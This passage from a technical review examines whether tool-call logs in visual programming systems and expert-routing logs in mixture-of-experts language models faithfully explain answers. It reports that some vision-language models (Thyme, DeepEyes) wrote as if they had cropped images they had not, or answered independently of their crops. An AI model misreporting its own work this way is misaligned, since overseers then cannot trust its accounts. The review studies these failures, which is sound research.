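Later systems avoid the problem of joint training by using tools that already work. *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) describes VisProg, in which the language model GPT-3 writes a program from the question, without access to the image. Each line calls one of 20 modules, such as a face detector, a cropping function or a model that answers simple questions about pictures. To decide whether a truck is to the left or right of some people wearing helmets, the program locates the people, crops the area on one side of them and checks it for a truck. VisProg displays the inputs and outputs of every step as a "visual rationale".

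This design removes two of the causes of unfaithful modules. A detector that receives only the word "car" can't use the word "red" from elsewhere in the question, and no training leads one tool to perform another's function.

The programs still produce wrong answers, but the log often shows why. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) reports a manual check of 100 VisProg examples from each of three datasets. Most errors came from the vision models, and very few from the programs. In one case, the question was whether a picture contained a plastic laptop or chair. The correct answer for the laptop was "yes", but the question-answering tool gave "no" a probability of 0.69, which made the final answer wrong. A user could find this faulty step in the log.

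Program errors can matter more when the language model is weaker. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) tested ViperGPT, a similar system that writes Python code. When CodeLlama-13B wrote the code, the program for one task was logically wrong and accuracy was almost zero. Anyone who can read the program can see that mistake.

Such a program explains less if one of its tools could answer the whole question. *PropTest* (2024) notes that these systems still rely on general vision-language models, either as tools or as a fallback when the code fails. A step that sends a hard question to such a model is as opaque as `extract-answer`. If the system used the fallback, the displayed program didn't produce the answer. In *VisualCoding* (2026), the system adopts a program's answer only if it passes checks on its validity and scope, so a log would need to record the result of those checks.

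*Vis2State* (Jin, Liu and Qian, 2026) provides the best evidence that a program can be a faithful explanation. The system first writes a structured description of a puzzle, such as the positions of the walls, the player and the goal in a maze. It then writes a program that can access the description but not the image. The researchers took 200 correctly solved questions from each of two datasets and edited the descriptions so that a different answer became correct. The unchanged programs gave the new answer 98.0% of the time on one dataset and 93.5% on the other. Edits that should not have affected the answer left it correct 100% and 98.5% of the time, respectively.

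This intervention shows that the programs use the descriptions. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show the descriptions are accurate. The test also went no further than the program's output. In normal use, the model that submits the final answer also has access to the image and could in principle disregard the program.

### Models that can ignore their tools

In many recent systems, a single model receives the image, calls the tools and writes the answer. In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied two of these, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, on questions about small objects in large photographs. Both can crop part of the photograph to examine it more closely. Only 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's came with a crop that showed any of the objects in question. A third model, Thyme, called its tools in fewer than 10% of runs but often wrote as if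 it had cropped the image. In Thyme's case, a log of tool calls would be more reliable than the model's own account.

*Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of systems that combine images and code, identifies the same failure more widely, noting that tool calls can run correctly and in the expected format without supplying any evidence relevant to the answer.

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, replaced every crop with one from a random part of the same image. On the same benchmark, DeepEyes's accuracy went from 83.3% to 83.8%, and Thyme's from 83.2% to 82.2%, so their answers hardly depended on the crops. But Mini-o3's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 23.6%, and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 91.1% to 30.4%. This was partly because the models kept requesting new crops until they reached a limit. When the researchers made them answer at that point, accuracy was still well below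 normal.

A model may gain little from the right image crop even if a wrong one can mislead it. In 70.7% of its runs, Qwen3-VL-8B either strongly favoured the correct answer before its first crop or gained almost nothing from any crop.

Crops matter more when the model can't answer without them. *VisualNeedle* (2026) tested commercial models on searches in scenes crowded with detail. Replacing the crops with black images cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 31.22% to 8.33% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 56.00% to 12.00%. With random crops, they scored 23.67% and 25.67%, respectively. Whether a tool call contributed to an answer therefore depends on the question as well as the model, but the tool's name stays the same.

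Hou and colleagues also tried a repair similar to supervising module outputs, training a model called CodeV with rewards for relevant crops as well as correct answers. CodeV gave a correct answer with a relevant crop on 68.0% of questions, compared with 49.7% for DeepEyes, though the two models had the same overall accuracy. But replacing CodeV's crops with random ones changed only 8.9% of its answers, often because it switched to answering without the crops. Its log can therefore show a relevant crop even when the model would have given the same answer without it.

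## Mixture-of-experts language models: what an expert's activity means

People name each module in a neural module network before training, but the experts in a language model have only numbers. Someone who reads "expert 37" in a log first has to find out whether it has a function that words can describe. Researchers disagree about whether experts generally do.

### How the layer works

A language model represents each token as a hidden state h, a list of up to a few thousand numbers that every layer updates. In each layer, an attention step first brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts replace that feed-forward network.

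The router is a grid of numbers P with one row for each expert. Multiplying it by the hidden state gives every expert a score, called a logit:

ℓ = P h

In the version that Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) describe in *Mixtral of Experts*, the model keeps the k highest logits and turns them into routing weights that add up to 1:

g_i = exp(ℓ_i) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j), where the sum covers only the chosen experts.

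The layer's output is the weighted sum y = Σ g_i E_i(h), which the model adds to the hidden state.

Suppose a layer has four experts and k is 2. To keep the arithmetic short, each expert outputs just two numbers. For the token "capital", the layer might compute the following:

| Expert | Logit | Routing weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.60 | (0.5, −1.0) |
| 2 | 0.5 | – | not computed |
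| 3 | 1.6 | 0.40 | (2.0, 1.0) |
| 4 | −1.0 | – | not computed |

The output is 0.60 × (0.5, −1.0) + 0.40 × (2.0, 1.0) = (1.1, −0.2). The log line would read: layer 9, token "capital", expert 1 (0.60), expert 3 (0.40).

This line would be the same if expert 2 had scored 1.59 and narrowly missed selection. It also makes expert 1 look more important than expert 3, although expert 3 contributed more (its weighted output has length 0.89, compared with 0.67 for expert 1).

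A real model makes many such choices. Mixtral picks 2 of 8 experts in each of 32 layers, which makes 64 choices per token. Qwen3-30B-A3B picks 8 of 128 in each of 48 layers, or 384 per token, so a log of a 500-token answer would contain 192,000 entries.

Left alone, training tends to send most tokens to a few experts and leave the others undertrained. Developers usually counter this with a load-balancing loss, an extra penalty for uneven use. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *OpenMoE*, used

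L = N Σ m_i p_i

where N is the number of experts, m_i is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i, and p_i is the average probability that the router gives it. With four experts and one choice per token, L is 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1 if use is perfectly even, and 4 if every token goes to the same expert with full confidence.

The load-balancing penalty does not depend on what tokens mean, so if a training batch is mostly medical text, it pushes the router to spread medical tokens across all the experts. *ST-MoE* (2022) reports experts for numbers, conjunctions and proper names in a multilingual model, but none for a particular language. It describes the absence of language experts as less surprising given load balancing.

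The router doesn't always choose the best available set of experts. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) found that, on the uncertain tokens that matter most in hard reasoning, other selections of the same number of experts would have predicted the next token better.

### Topics or tokens

The first detailed studies of open models mostly counted which experts processed which text. Jiang and colleagues found no obvious sign that Mixtral's experts specialised in subjects such as biology or philosophy, although they had expected that some might. The mix of experts was very similar for physics and mathematics papers, medical abstracts and philosophy papers, and only a set of computer-generated mathematics problems differed slightly. Routing did depend on the form of the text. For example, the router often sent the word "self" in Python code to the same expert, and in the first and last layers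 it always sent indentation in code to the same experts.

Xue and colleagues found that their OpenMoE model routed mainly by token, regardless of context. The fragment "ed" went to the same few experts whether it ended "preferred" or "led". The tokens most often routed to Expert 21 included "=", "and" and the line break. These are common in code and mathematics, so the expert received much of both and looked like a specialist in them. The router learned these assignments very early in training and kept them even when the developers changed the training data.

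*OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) reported much clearer specialisation in a model that picks 8 of 64 experts for each token. If routing were random, each expert would process 12.5% of the tokens in any domain, but one expert in the first layer processed nearly 100% of the tokens from scientific papers. In layer 7, expert 7 was the first choice for 98% of occurrences of "Jesus" and 90% of "God", while expert 3 was often the first choice for family words such as "brother" and "daughter". Expert 37 was the first choice for every occurrence of "Sunday", "Christmas" and "rugby" in the sample.

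The same tests showed little specialisation in Mixtral. Muennighoff et al. and Xue et al. both suggest that this is because Mixtral's developers probably made its experts by copying the feed-forward network of an ordinary model, so the experts would have started with the same knowledge.

The percentages that Muennighoff and colleagues measured are the share of a domain's tokens that go to an expert, P(expert | domain). Someone reading a log needs P(domain | expert), the chance that the text comes from that domain given that the expert was active, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose scientific papers make up 2% of all text, an expert processes all of their tokens, and load balancing gives it 12.5% of tokens overall. Then only 0.02 / 0.125 = 16% of the tokens it processes come from scientific papers. Someone who sees this expert in the log and concludes that the text was a scientific paper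 will be wrong 84% of the time.

Muennighoff and colleagues also found that routing in later layers depends more on the token the model is about to predict than on the input token. If a log lists an expert beside "capital", a reader may therefore associate the expert with the wrong word.

### Labels written by language models

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX (a language for typesetting mathematics), rather than specializing in topics or sorting tokens.

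Their first evidence concerns neurons, the individual numbers computed inside a network. They took 12 models, some with experts and some without, and trained simple classifiers to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and features of code, from a few neurons at a time. A single neuron was often enough in mixture-of-experts models, but classifiers limited to one neuron did noticeably worse in ordinary models. However, they used the best expert for each concept and tested it only on tokens that the router had sent there. If one of an expert's neurons detects LaTeX, the expert can recognise LaTeX, but it may also respond to many other things.

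They then labelled experts automatically. For each expert, they collected 20 passages in which it contributed most to the hidden state, measured by g_i‖E_i(h)‖, the length of its weighted output. They preferred this measure to the routing weight because an expert can be chosen and still output almost nothing. They gave a language model the passages and the words that the expert's output made more likely, and it generated a one-sentence label. A language model also scored each label by judging whether it fitted each of ten passages in which the expert was active and ten in which it was not.

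Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8 in the tested layers of three models. One expert handled patents and legal citations, and another handled the administrative geography of Iran. A third completed jargon from role-playing games, such as the abbreviation DR for "Damage Reduction".

The researchers tested whether the labels described what the experts do by writing new sentences to fit them. For example, one expert should become active at "the" in "We need to address the elephant in the room" and make "room" more likely. They tested 30 experts from OLMoE with 20 sentences each, and in most cases the expert was among the top eight contributors to the target word. The router did not select the expert 80% of the time on sentences written for other experts.

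This supports the labels less than it seems to. OLMoE runs only eight experts at a time, so ranking in the top eight mostly shows that the router picked the expert. An expert picked at random would be idle for 87.5% of tokens, so 80% on the other sentences is roughly the level expected by chance. The better evidence is that the labels predicted when the router would pick the expert.

Herbst and colleagues also divided the model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 groups of related words and measured how strongly each expert's output favoured particular groups. In late layers, experts looked most specialised with the finest grouping, which they take as evidence that experts perform narrow tasks. But merging groups can never increase this kind of score, so finer groupings tend to score higher anyway, and only the size of the difference between fine and coarse groupings is informative.

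### Unrelated features in one expert

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, agree that routing follows fine-grained distinctions but deny that a typical expert handles only one of them. They argue that text contains far more fine-grained subjects and constructions than a layer has experts, so each expert has to cover several. These may be related, such as anatomy, diseases and surgery, or unrelated.

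To find out, they needed a way to list what a hidden state represents. Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons by letting concepts share neurons, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It converts a hidden state x into a much longer list z, in which almost every entry is zero, and then rebuilds x from z:

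z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

TopK keeps the largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights W and offsets b to minimize the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Each entry of z is called a feature, and people can often describe what makes it active. For OLMoE, Lasy and colleagues trained autoencoders with 32,768 features, of which 32 could be active per token.

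For each expert, the researchers took the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would choose it. A language model described every feature, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had a single domain, its 20 features should all fall into one cluster. If features were assigned at random to 50 equal clusters, they would fall into an average of 50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰) ≈ 16.6 clusters. The actual averages were 11.3 in one layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and 10.8 in one layer of OLMoE.

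So the experts were about a third of the way from chance to covering a single domain. Even a single-domain expert could span more than one cluster, and a medical expert's features could reasonably fall into three or four of the 50. But 11 clusters are hard to reconcile with any ordinary single domain. One expert's description covered both "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs".

Lasy and colleagues offer two reasons why training might produce such combinations. Recipes and C++ code rarely appear together, so one expert can handle both without the two interfering. Load balancing also spreads the tokens of any one subject across experts, particularly when each training batch covers only a few subjects.

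Their RouterInterp method uses these features to explain routing. For each of an expert's 45 most predictive features, it collects passages in which the feature was active and the router chose the expert, and others in which the feature was active but the router did not choose it. A language model turns these into one description, and another uses the description to predict whether the expert was active in new passages. On gpt-oss-20b, these predictions had an average F1 score of 0.49, compared with 0.30 for lists of the tokens most often sent to each expert. When they applied Herbst and colleagues' method to the same model, it scored 0.38.

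### Why the labels score so differently

Herbst and colleagues' scores were mostly above 0.8, but they and Lasy and colleagues gave their labels very different tests.

| | Herbst and colleagues | Lasy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per expert | 10 active, 10 inactive | 15 active, 85 inactive |
| Active passages | The expert's strongest activity | Any passage with a token sent to the expert |
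| What counts as a match | A rough fit | A specific match in context |
| F1 from always answering "active" | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| F1 of the labels | Mostly above 0.8 | 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b, 0.60 on OLMoE |

On OLMoE, the same labelling method scored mostly above 0.8 in its inventors' test but 0.305 in the stricter one, below the 0.342 for token lists. Differences in the language models and layers used may explain some of the drop, but the choice of passages probably matters a lot. Labels based on an expert's strongest activity can describe that activity well but miss most of the rest.

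The stricter test is closer to what a log reader has to do, because a log records every activation, not just the strongest. Even the better descriptions would often mislead the reader. On gpt-oss-20b, when a RouterInterp description predicted that the expert was active, the prediction was right only 47% of the time.

A third group did find domain specialists, but by a looser definition. Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, gave each expert a score for mathematics:

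score = P(expert | domain) × [P(important token | expert) − P(common token | expert)]

An expert scores highly if it is often active on mathematics questions and mostly processes the tokens in them that matter to the model's predictions. When the researchers tripled the router's weight for the top-scoring expert in each of ten models, every model answered more mathematics questions correctly. This is good evidence that these experts are useful for mathematics. But an expert can score highly while also being active on biology or law, so the top-scoring experts may also handle unrelated topics, such as spices.

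### Routing and the geometry of hidden states

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that specialisation comes from the hidden states and not from the router. Their first proposition compares the router's scores for two tokens, i and j:

‖P h_i − P h_j‖ ≤ ‖P Π_r‖ × ‖Π_r(h_i − h_j)‖ + ‖P(I − Π_r)(h_i − h_j)‖

The left-hand side is the distance between the two sets of scores. Π_r keeps only the r main directions, those in which hidden states vary most, and I − Π_r keeps the rest. The first term on the right is the router's maximum sensitivity to the main directions times the distance between the tokens in those directions. The last term covers the remaining directions and is small if most of the variation lies in the main ones, as it did in the models examined.

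To prove this, we split the difference h_i − h_j into its part in the main directions and the rest, and multiply both parts by P. The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, and ‖P Π_r‖ is by definition the most the router can stretch a difference in the main directions.

Tokens with similar hidden states must get similar router scores, so they usually go to the same experts. But when experts' scores are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, as the rounding errors in Ma and colleagues' experiment showed.

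Similar expert use doesn't imply similar hidden states. A router could score expert 1 by the first number in the hidden state and expert 2 by the second, and ignore the third. It would then give identical scores to the hidden states (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 9), which are far apart. Real routers also reduce a long hidden state to a much shorter list of scores, so very different states can lead to the same experts. The paper's abstract calls similar hidden states "necessary and sufficient" for similar expert use, but its experiments support only "sufficient".

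On this account, explaining why the router chose expert 37 requires explaining why the hidden state was as it was. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick conclude that understanding specialisation is at least as hard as understanding hidden states. RouterInterp fits this account well, since its features describe the hidden state. The two papers differ mainly in their optimism that people can read such descriptions.

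Their second proposition concerns load balancing. Each hidden state can be written as h_i = μ + ξ_i, where μ is shared by all tokens and ξ_i is specific to each. They prove, for a simplified loss and small logits, that training a router only to balance its load makes Pμ almost the same for every expert. The shared part then raises or lowers all the scores almost equally, so it has almost no effect on which experts are chosen. If this holds even roughly in practice, routing logs will tend not to reflect whatever a model's inputs have in common. The deeper layers of gpt-oss-20b showed the expected pattern, while a model trained without a load-balancing loss did not.

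One experiment used solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition mathematics problems. The researchers ran these solutions through three mixture-of-experts models and, for each solution, found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the expert activity. They measured the overlap between two sets by dividing the number of experts in both by the number in either. The sets overlapped by about 60% when different models had solved the same problem, and by roughly the same amount when one model had solved different problems. The overlap was considerably higher for two solutions to the same problem by the same model.

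So who wrote the solution affected routing about as much as the problem did. This undermines attempts to infer a solution's mathematical content from the experts it uses. But every text was a solution to a competition problem, so the result doesn't show that subject matter has no effect on routing. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared mathematics texts with general web pages, they found that hidden states differed more between the two collections than within them. They use this to explain why earlier researchers had found experts that specialized in particular domains.

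Routing also changed between reading and writing. In its later layers, gpt-oss-20b used almost identical experts to read a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. Expert use then diverged as the model answered the exam question. A log of only the experts used on the prompt would therefore be a poor guide to which experts produce the answer.

Context also affected routing. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the token "apple" went to much the same experts whether the text was about daily life or programming, but in later layers it went to increasingly different ones. This contradicts Xue and colleagues' finding that context does not affect routing. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick attribute that finding to insufficient training of OpenMoE.

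### The standing committee

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for experts that are active whatever the subject. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, into nine domains and averaged the routing weights in each. They defined a layer's "standing committee" as the experts that rank among the top k in more than 80% of the domains and have the best combinations of high and stable rank.

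Every layer of the three models had a committee of experts. In the highlighted layers, committees of two to five experts received between 30% and 70.5% of the total routing weight. The highest share was in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where the committee was four of the 64 experts in one layer. The average overlap between two domains' top experts was about 0.87. In a model that picks eight experts, the overlap is 0.78 if two domains share seven of them and 1 if they share all eight.

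This seems to contradict Muennighoff and colleagues' finding of domain specialists, especially since OLMoE was one of the three models. But they counted every token, while Wang, Xu and colleagues by default recorded routing only at the last token of each question. At that point the model is about to choose an answer, whether the subject is chemistry or law. If its hidden states are similar for that reason, then by the geometry argument the same experts will be active. A committee identified this way might specialise in answering multiple-choice questions.

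Wang, Xu and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the analysis on web text in ten languages, which they sorted into four groups. DeepSeek-V2-Lite again had small committees of one to four experts per layer, but most of the members differed from those on the exam. In the 14 layers where the paper reports both results, only 8 of the 32 experts on the exam committees were also on the web-text committees. In one middle layer, experts 28, 43 and 54 dominated on the exam, while expert 16 dominated on the web text.

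The concentration of routing therefore seems robust, but the committee changes with the kind of text. An expert that dominates across exam subjects but drops out on web pages is specialised, though not by subject. The committees are compatible with load balancing, which evens out use over the whole mix of training text but doesn't prevent a few experts from dominating on one kind of token.

An expert that is active on nearly every question is almost useless for telling questions apart in a log, but it may still be important to the answers. Wang, Xu and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply when they suppressed a committee, though they did not systematically compare this with suppressing other experts.

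### What "expert 37 was active" tells a reader

Suppose a log of OLMoE shows that expert 37 in layer 7 was active. Expert 37 in layer 8 is a different network, so the log has to identify the layer as well as the expert. The reader can infer that the router gave this expert one of the eight highest scores for the token's hidden state, and that the expert's output, scaled by its routing weight, went into the layer's output. If the log also records the size of the scaled output, the reader can tell whether the contribution was large or close to zero.

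Although the router sends "Christmas" and "rugby" to this expert, the expert's activity does not show that the text was about holidays or sport. To justify that conclusion, someone would have to check a random sample of everything the expert processes, not just the words most strongly associated with it. Lasy and colleagues' results suggest that the sample would be mixed. Herbst and colleagues themselves recommend treating labels as tentative and testing them with interventions and unfamiliar text.

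Many log entries together can reveal much more than one. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite security research in which routing patterns leaked information about users' queries. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that groups of experts that are active together, including across layers, may be easier to interpret than single experts. But even if an eavesdropper could work out a user's question from the routing log, the log would not explain the model's answer. To explain it, an engineer would also need to know whether the answer would have changed if the router had picked a different expert.

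## Removing the chosen expert: does routing show which one mattered?

An expert that the router picks may still output almost nothing, and even a large output may make no difference if the other chosen experts supply much the same information. The most direct test is ablation, in which researchers set the expert's output to zero, run the rest of the model as usual and see how the prediction changes.

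### An audit of routing statistics

Developers often delete experts to save memory, which they call pruning, and many use routing statistics to decide which ones to delete. Engmann and colleagues tested whether four of these statistics predict the effect of an ablation:

- utilization rate, or how often the router picks the expert;
- activation norm, or how large the expert's activity typically is;
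- mean routing weight on the tokens where the expert is active;
- activation standard deviation, or how much the expert's activity varies.

They measured an expert's importance at a token by the increase in the model's loss:

ΔL = log(p_with / p_without)

Here p_with is the probability the intact model gives to the actual next word, and p_without is that word's probability after the ablation. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An increase of 0.1 nats means the probability fell by about 10%, and an increase of 0.69 nats means it halved.

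The audit covered 60 combinations of model, layer and statistic, using five layers each from OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. For each combination, the researchers sampled 200 positions in Wikipedia text and ranked the experts active at each position by the statistic. They ablated the highest-ranked expert, restored it, and then ablated the lowest-ranked one. If the statistic picks out important experts, the first ablation should usually do more damage.

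They summarised the results with Cohen's d, which is the mean of the 200 differences in damage divided by their standard deviation. All 60 values of d were below 0.23. If the differences follow a bell curve, a d of 0.23 means the higher-ranked expert matters more at about 59% of positions, compared with 50% for a useless statistic.

None of them passed the significance test either. With 20 tests per model, one would probably look significant by chance at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, so the researchers required p < 0.05/20 = 0.0025. They also required the Wilcoxon test to agree, because it is less sensitive to a few extreme values.

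As a control, Engmann and colleagues ranked the experts by their routing weight at the token in question, which is the number a detailed module log would contain. This worked in only one of 15 layers, the last layer of OLMoE, where d was 0.231 (p = 0.0013, against a threshold of 0.01 for this smaller set of tests). They conclude that their method could detect a real effect, so the other statistics did not fail for lack of data.

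That conclusion is a bit too strong. The best ordinary statistic reached a d of 0.222, in Qwen's last layer. Its p-value of 0.002 met the 0.0025 threshold, and it failed only because the Wilcoxon test gave 0.036. But the control's Wilcoxon result was 0.019, so the control would also have failed if it had needed to pass both tests at its threshold of 0.01. With 200 positions, a true d of 0.2 would meet the 0.0025 threshold only about 40% of the time.

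There may be a small real effect. Of the 60 values, 44 were positive, including 14 of the 15 for activation norm, though the tests within a model are not independent. But the average d for activation norm was only about 0.065, so the higher-ranked expert would matter more at roughly 53% of positions, which is nearly useless for telling which expert in a log mattered.

Engmann and colleagues acknowledge that their confidence intervals are wide, at about ±0.14, and that they ablated only one expert at one position at a time. All three models also have many experts and run only 6.7% to 12.5% of them per token. Routing statistics might work better in a model such as Mixtral, which runs two of its eight experts per token.

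### Removing seven of eight experts

The routing weight may fail to show which expert mattered because many experts are redundant. OLMoE runs eight experts per layer. At 500 positions, Engmann and colleagues removed up to seven of the eight from one layer, starting with the expert that had the highest routing weight. The table shows the increase in loss, in nats, for three of the six layers they tested.

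| Layer | One removed, mean | Seven removed, mean | Seven removed, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first) | 0.009 | 0.028 | 0.433 |
| 9 | 0.029 | 0.083 | 0.709 |
| 15 (last) | 0.082 | 0.431 | 2.633 |

In the tested layers from 0 to 9, removing seven experts never raised the mean loss by more than 0.083 nats, equivalent to an 8% fall in the probability of the next word. Even in the last layer, removal had little effect at most positions, with a median increase below 0.02 nats. But at one position in 20, the loss rose by at least 2.633 nats, which cuts the probability to 7% of its original value or less.

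Engmann and colleagues argue that this is why pruning works, because if almost any choice of experts is harmless, a bad selection rule looks as good as a good one. *FN-Prune* (2026) is more favourable to the statistics, noting that an expert's selection frequency predicts the damage from its removal well enough for moderate pruning.

Both can be right, because pruning deletes an expert everywhere. The average damage per token is

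P(expert is active) × mean ΔL when it is active.

Suppose expert A is active on 20% of tokens and expert B on 2%, and removing either raises the loss by 0.05 nats on each token where it is active. Deleting A then raises the average loss by 0.01 nats per token, and deleting B raises it by 0.001. Utilization correctly predicts that deleting A does more harm overall, but the two experts matter equally at a token where both are active. The audit compared experts only at tokens where both were active.

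In *MoE Lens*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026) also found redundancy. DeepSeekMoE normally runs six routed experts per layer. When they kept only the one with the highest routing weight, perplexity (e raised to the mean loss) increased by about 5%. This doesn't show that the top expert is special, since OLMoE did almost as well without its top seven experts in early layers.

Chaudhari and colleagues also report that hidden states computed with one expert and with six had a cosine similarity of up to 0.95 in some layers. (The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) But they added the experts' output to the existing hidden state before comparing. If that state has length 10, and two experts each add a vector of length 1 at right angles to it and to each other, the cosine between the two resulting states is 100/101, or about 0.99, even though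 the cosine between the experts' outputs is 0. The perplexity result is therefore much better evidence than the cosine similarity.

Redundancy also depends on training. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) measured the loss from removing an expert in small models trained on the same data once or 32 times. Repetition multiplied that loss by 1.1 in a model with 16 experts and by 2.3 in one with 128. So an engineer can't assume that two models with the same design are equally redundant.

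### Knockouts that changed the answer

Removing an expert chosen for a particular prompt can have a large effect. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, gave a model the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious". When they removed the expert with the highest routing weight in one layer, the probability of "brain" as the next word fell from 15.6% to 3.9%. This drop of 1.39 nats is about 17 times the mean damage from removing seven experts in layer 9 of OLMoE.

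They also blocked experts labelled by the words each one promotes. Blocking a single expert lowered the probability of time words by 33.7% and of place words by 23.2%. Blocking the experts for numbers and for connectives such as "Moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely picked them on the test prompts. A module log would have been useful here to show that these experts were rarely used.

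"Brain" is only one example, and a striking one. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but each layer runs only about a dozen of its 1,024 experts, so a random one was almost certainly idle. A fairer comparison would remove another active expert. The models were also tiny, with 76 to 84 million parameters, and each expert could read from only one direction in the hidden state and write to only one. This makes it much easier for an expert to have a single function than in a normal model.

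Stronger evidence comes from full-size models. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) asked models factual questions in up to 42 languages. A model often knew the answer in only some languages, so for each question they looked for experts with higher routing weights in the languages where it answered correctly. They excluded experts that were prominent on many questions, then switched off the remaining candidates and asked the question again.

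Switching off the experts identified for each question, an average of 20 out of 5,760, made GLM-4.5-Air lose 48.0% of its correct answers. The loss was only 5.0% when the same number of random experts were switched off, and 7.3% with the experts identified for a different question. The last comparison shows that most of these experts mattered to the particular question rather than to answering questions in general. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the loss was 35.5%, compared with 4.4% for random experts.

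The method works only for facts that a model gets right only some of the time. It was markedly less effective when the model had answered correctly in more than 80% of languages, perhaps because well-known facts have more backup within the model. The method also removes a group of experts at once, so it doesn't show that any one of them was essential.

Redundancy among experts is common, but a few experts seem essential to almost everything a model does. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing a handful of them from Qwen3-30B-A3B or DeepSeek-R1 made the models repeat themselves and lose their ability to reason. These experts were largely the same for English, Chinese, mathematics and code. *What Gets Activated* (2026) also found that a small number of experts had most of the influence in three models.

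### Direct logit attribution

In their test with the sentence about the elephant in the room, Herbst and colleagues instead ranked experts by their estimated contribution to the target word, "room", using a method called direct logit attribution.

The method relies on the fact that a model's final hidden state is a sum of the outputs of all its components. The model rescales this sum and compares it with a vector for each word in its vocabulary to get that word's score, or logit. If the rescaling is treated as fixed, each component's share of the score for word t is approximately

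A = LN(v) · u_t

where v is the component's output, LN is the fixed rescaling and u_t is the vector for the word. An expert with a large A for "room" pushed the model directly towards "room".

This is weaker evidence than an ablation because nobody changes anything and reruns the model. The calculation includes only the direct path from the expert to the final score. Later layers also receive the expert's output, and they may amplify it, cancel it or use it for something else. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu note in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) that the method becomes less accurate further from the output. Herbst and colleagues used it in layers 4, 9 and 14 of a 16-layer model, so the results for layer 14 are probably the most reliable. Even a perfect attribution wouldn't show whether the model would still have chosen "room" without that expert.

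### Forcing an expert to run

Researchers can also make the router pick an expert it would not have chosen. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, tried this on colons in Python code, which Qwen3-30B-A3B normally follows with a type such as "int". When they steered the colon towards the experts that usually process colons in clock times, the share of digits in the output rose from 8.7% to 79.2%. When they steered it towards random experts, the share was 1.8%.

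Steering towards an expert associated with religion also made religious words more likely, though the generated text changed little. The steering typically gave the chosen expert a routing weight of about 0.96, while a top-ranked expert normally gets about 0.42. At a weight of 0.42, the religion expert still raised the probability of religious words to 3.45 times its normal level. At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, it had no effect.

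Athmaram and colleagues then did the reverse and removed a religion expert that the router had picked on its own. Across 64 prompts, the probability of religious words fell by 0.26 percentage points more than when they removed a comparable expert, and the confidence interval included zero. So an expert that can push a model towards a topic isn't necessarily needed when the topic comes up naturally. Someone reading a log usually wants to know what the expert did, which the forcing experiment doesn't show.

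In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) improved performance by steering. They identified experts that were much more active on English mathematics problems than on general English text, then raised those experts' router scores in the middle layers while each model solved problems in ten other languages. Average accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.0% in Qwen3-30B-A3B, from 57.5% to 58.9% in Phi-3.5-MoE and from 68.9% to 71.5% in gpt-oss-20b. A similar experiment with medical questions raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.0 points.

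Switching experts off never helped, and steering outside the middle layers made performance worse. Random changes to routing also tended to do harm, which is good evidence that it matters which experts are used. But the gains are small, and the researchers tuned the intervention separately for each model. The same steering lowered scores on the English mathematics problems by 0.4 to 2.4 points.

### Why the averages and the targeted tests differ

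Most tokens are easy to predict, so an average over ordinary text can hide large effects on a few. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* compared the router's choice in the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B with 32 other sets of eight experts at each token in correct solutions to mathematics problems. On the 79% of tokens where the alternatives gave the next token an average probability above 90%, the best set beat the router's choice by only 0.2 percentage points. On the 7% where the alternatives averaged 50% or less, the best set beat it by 20.4 points.

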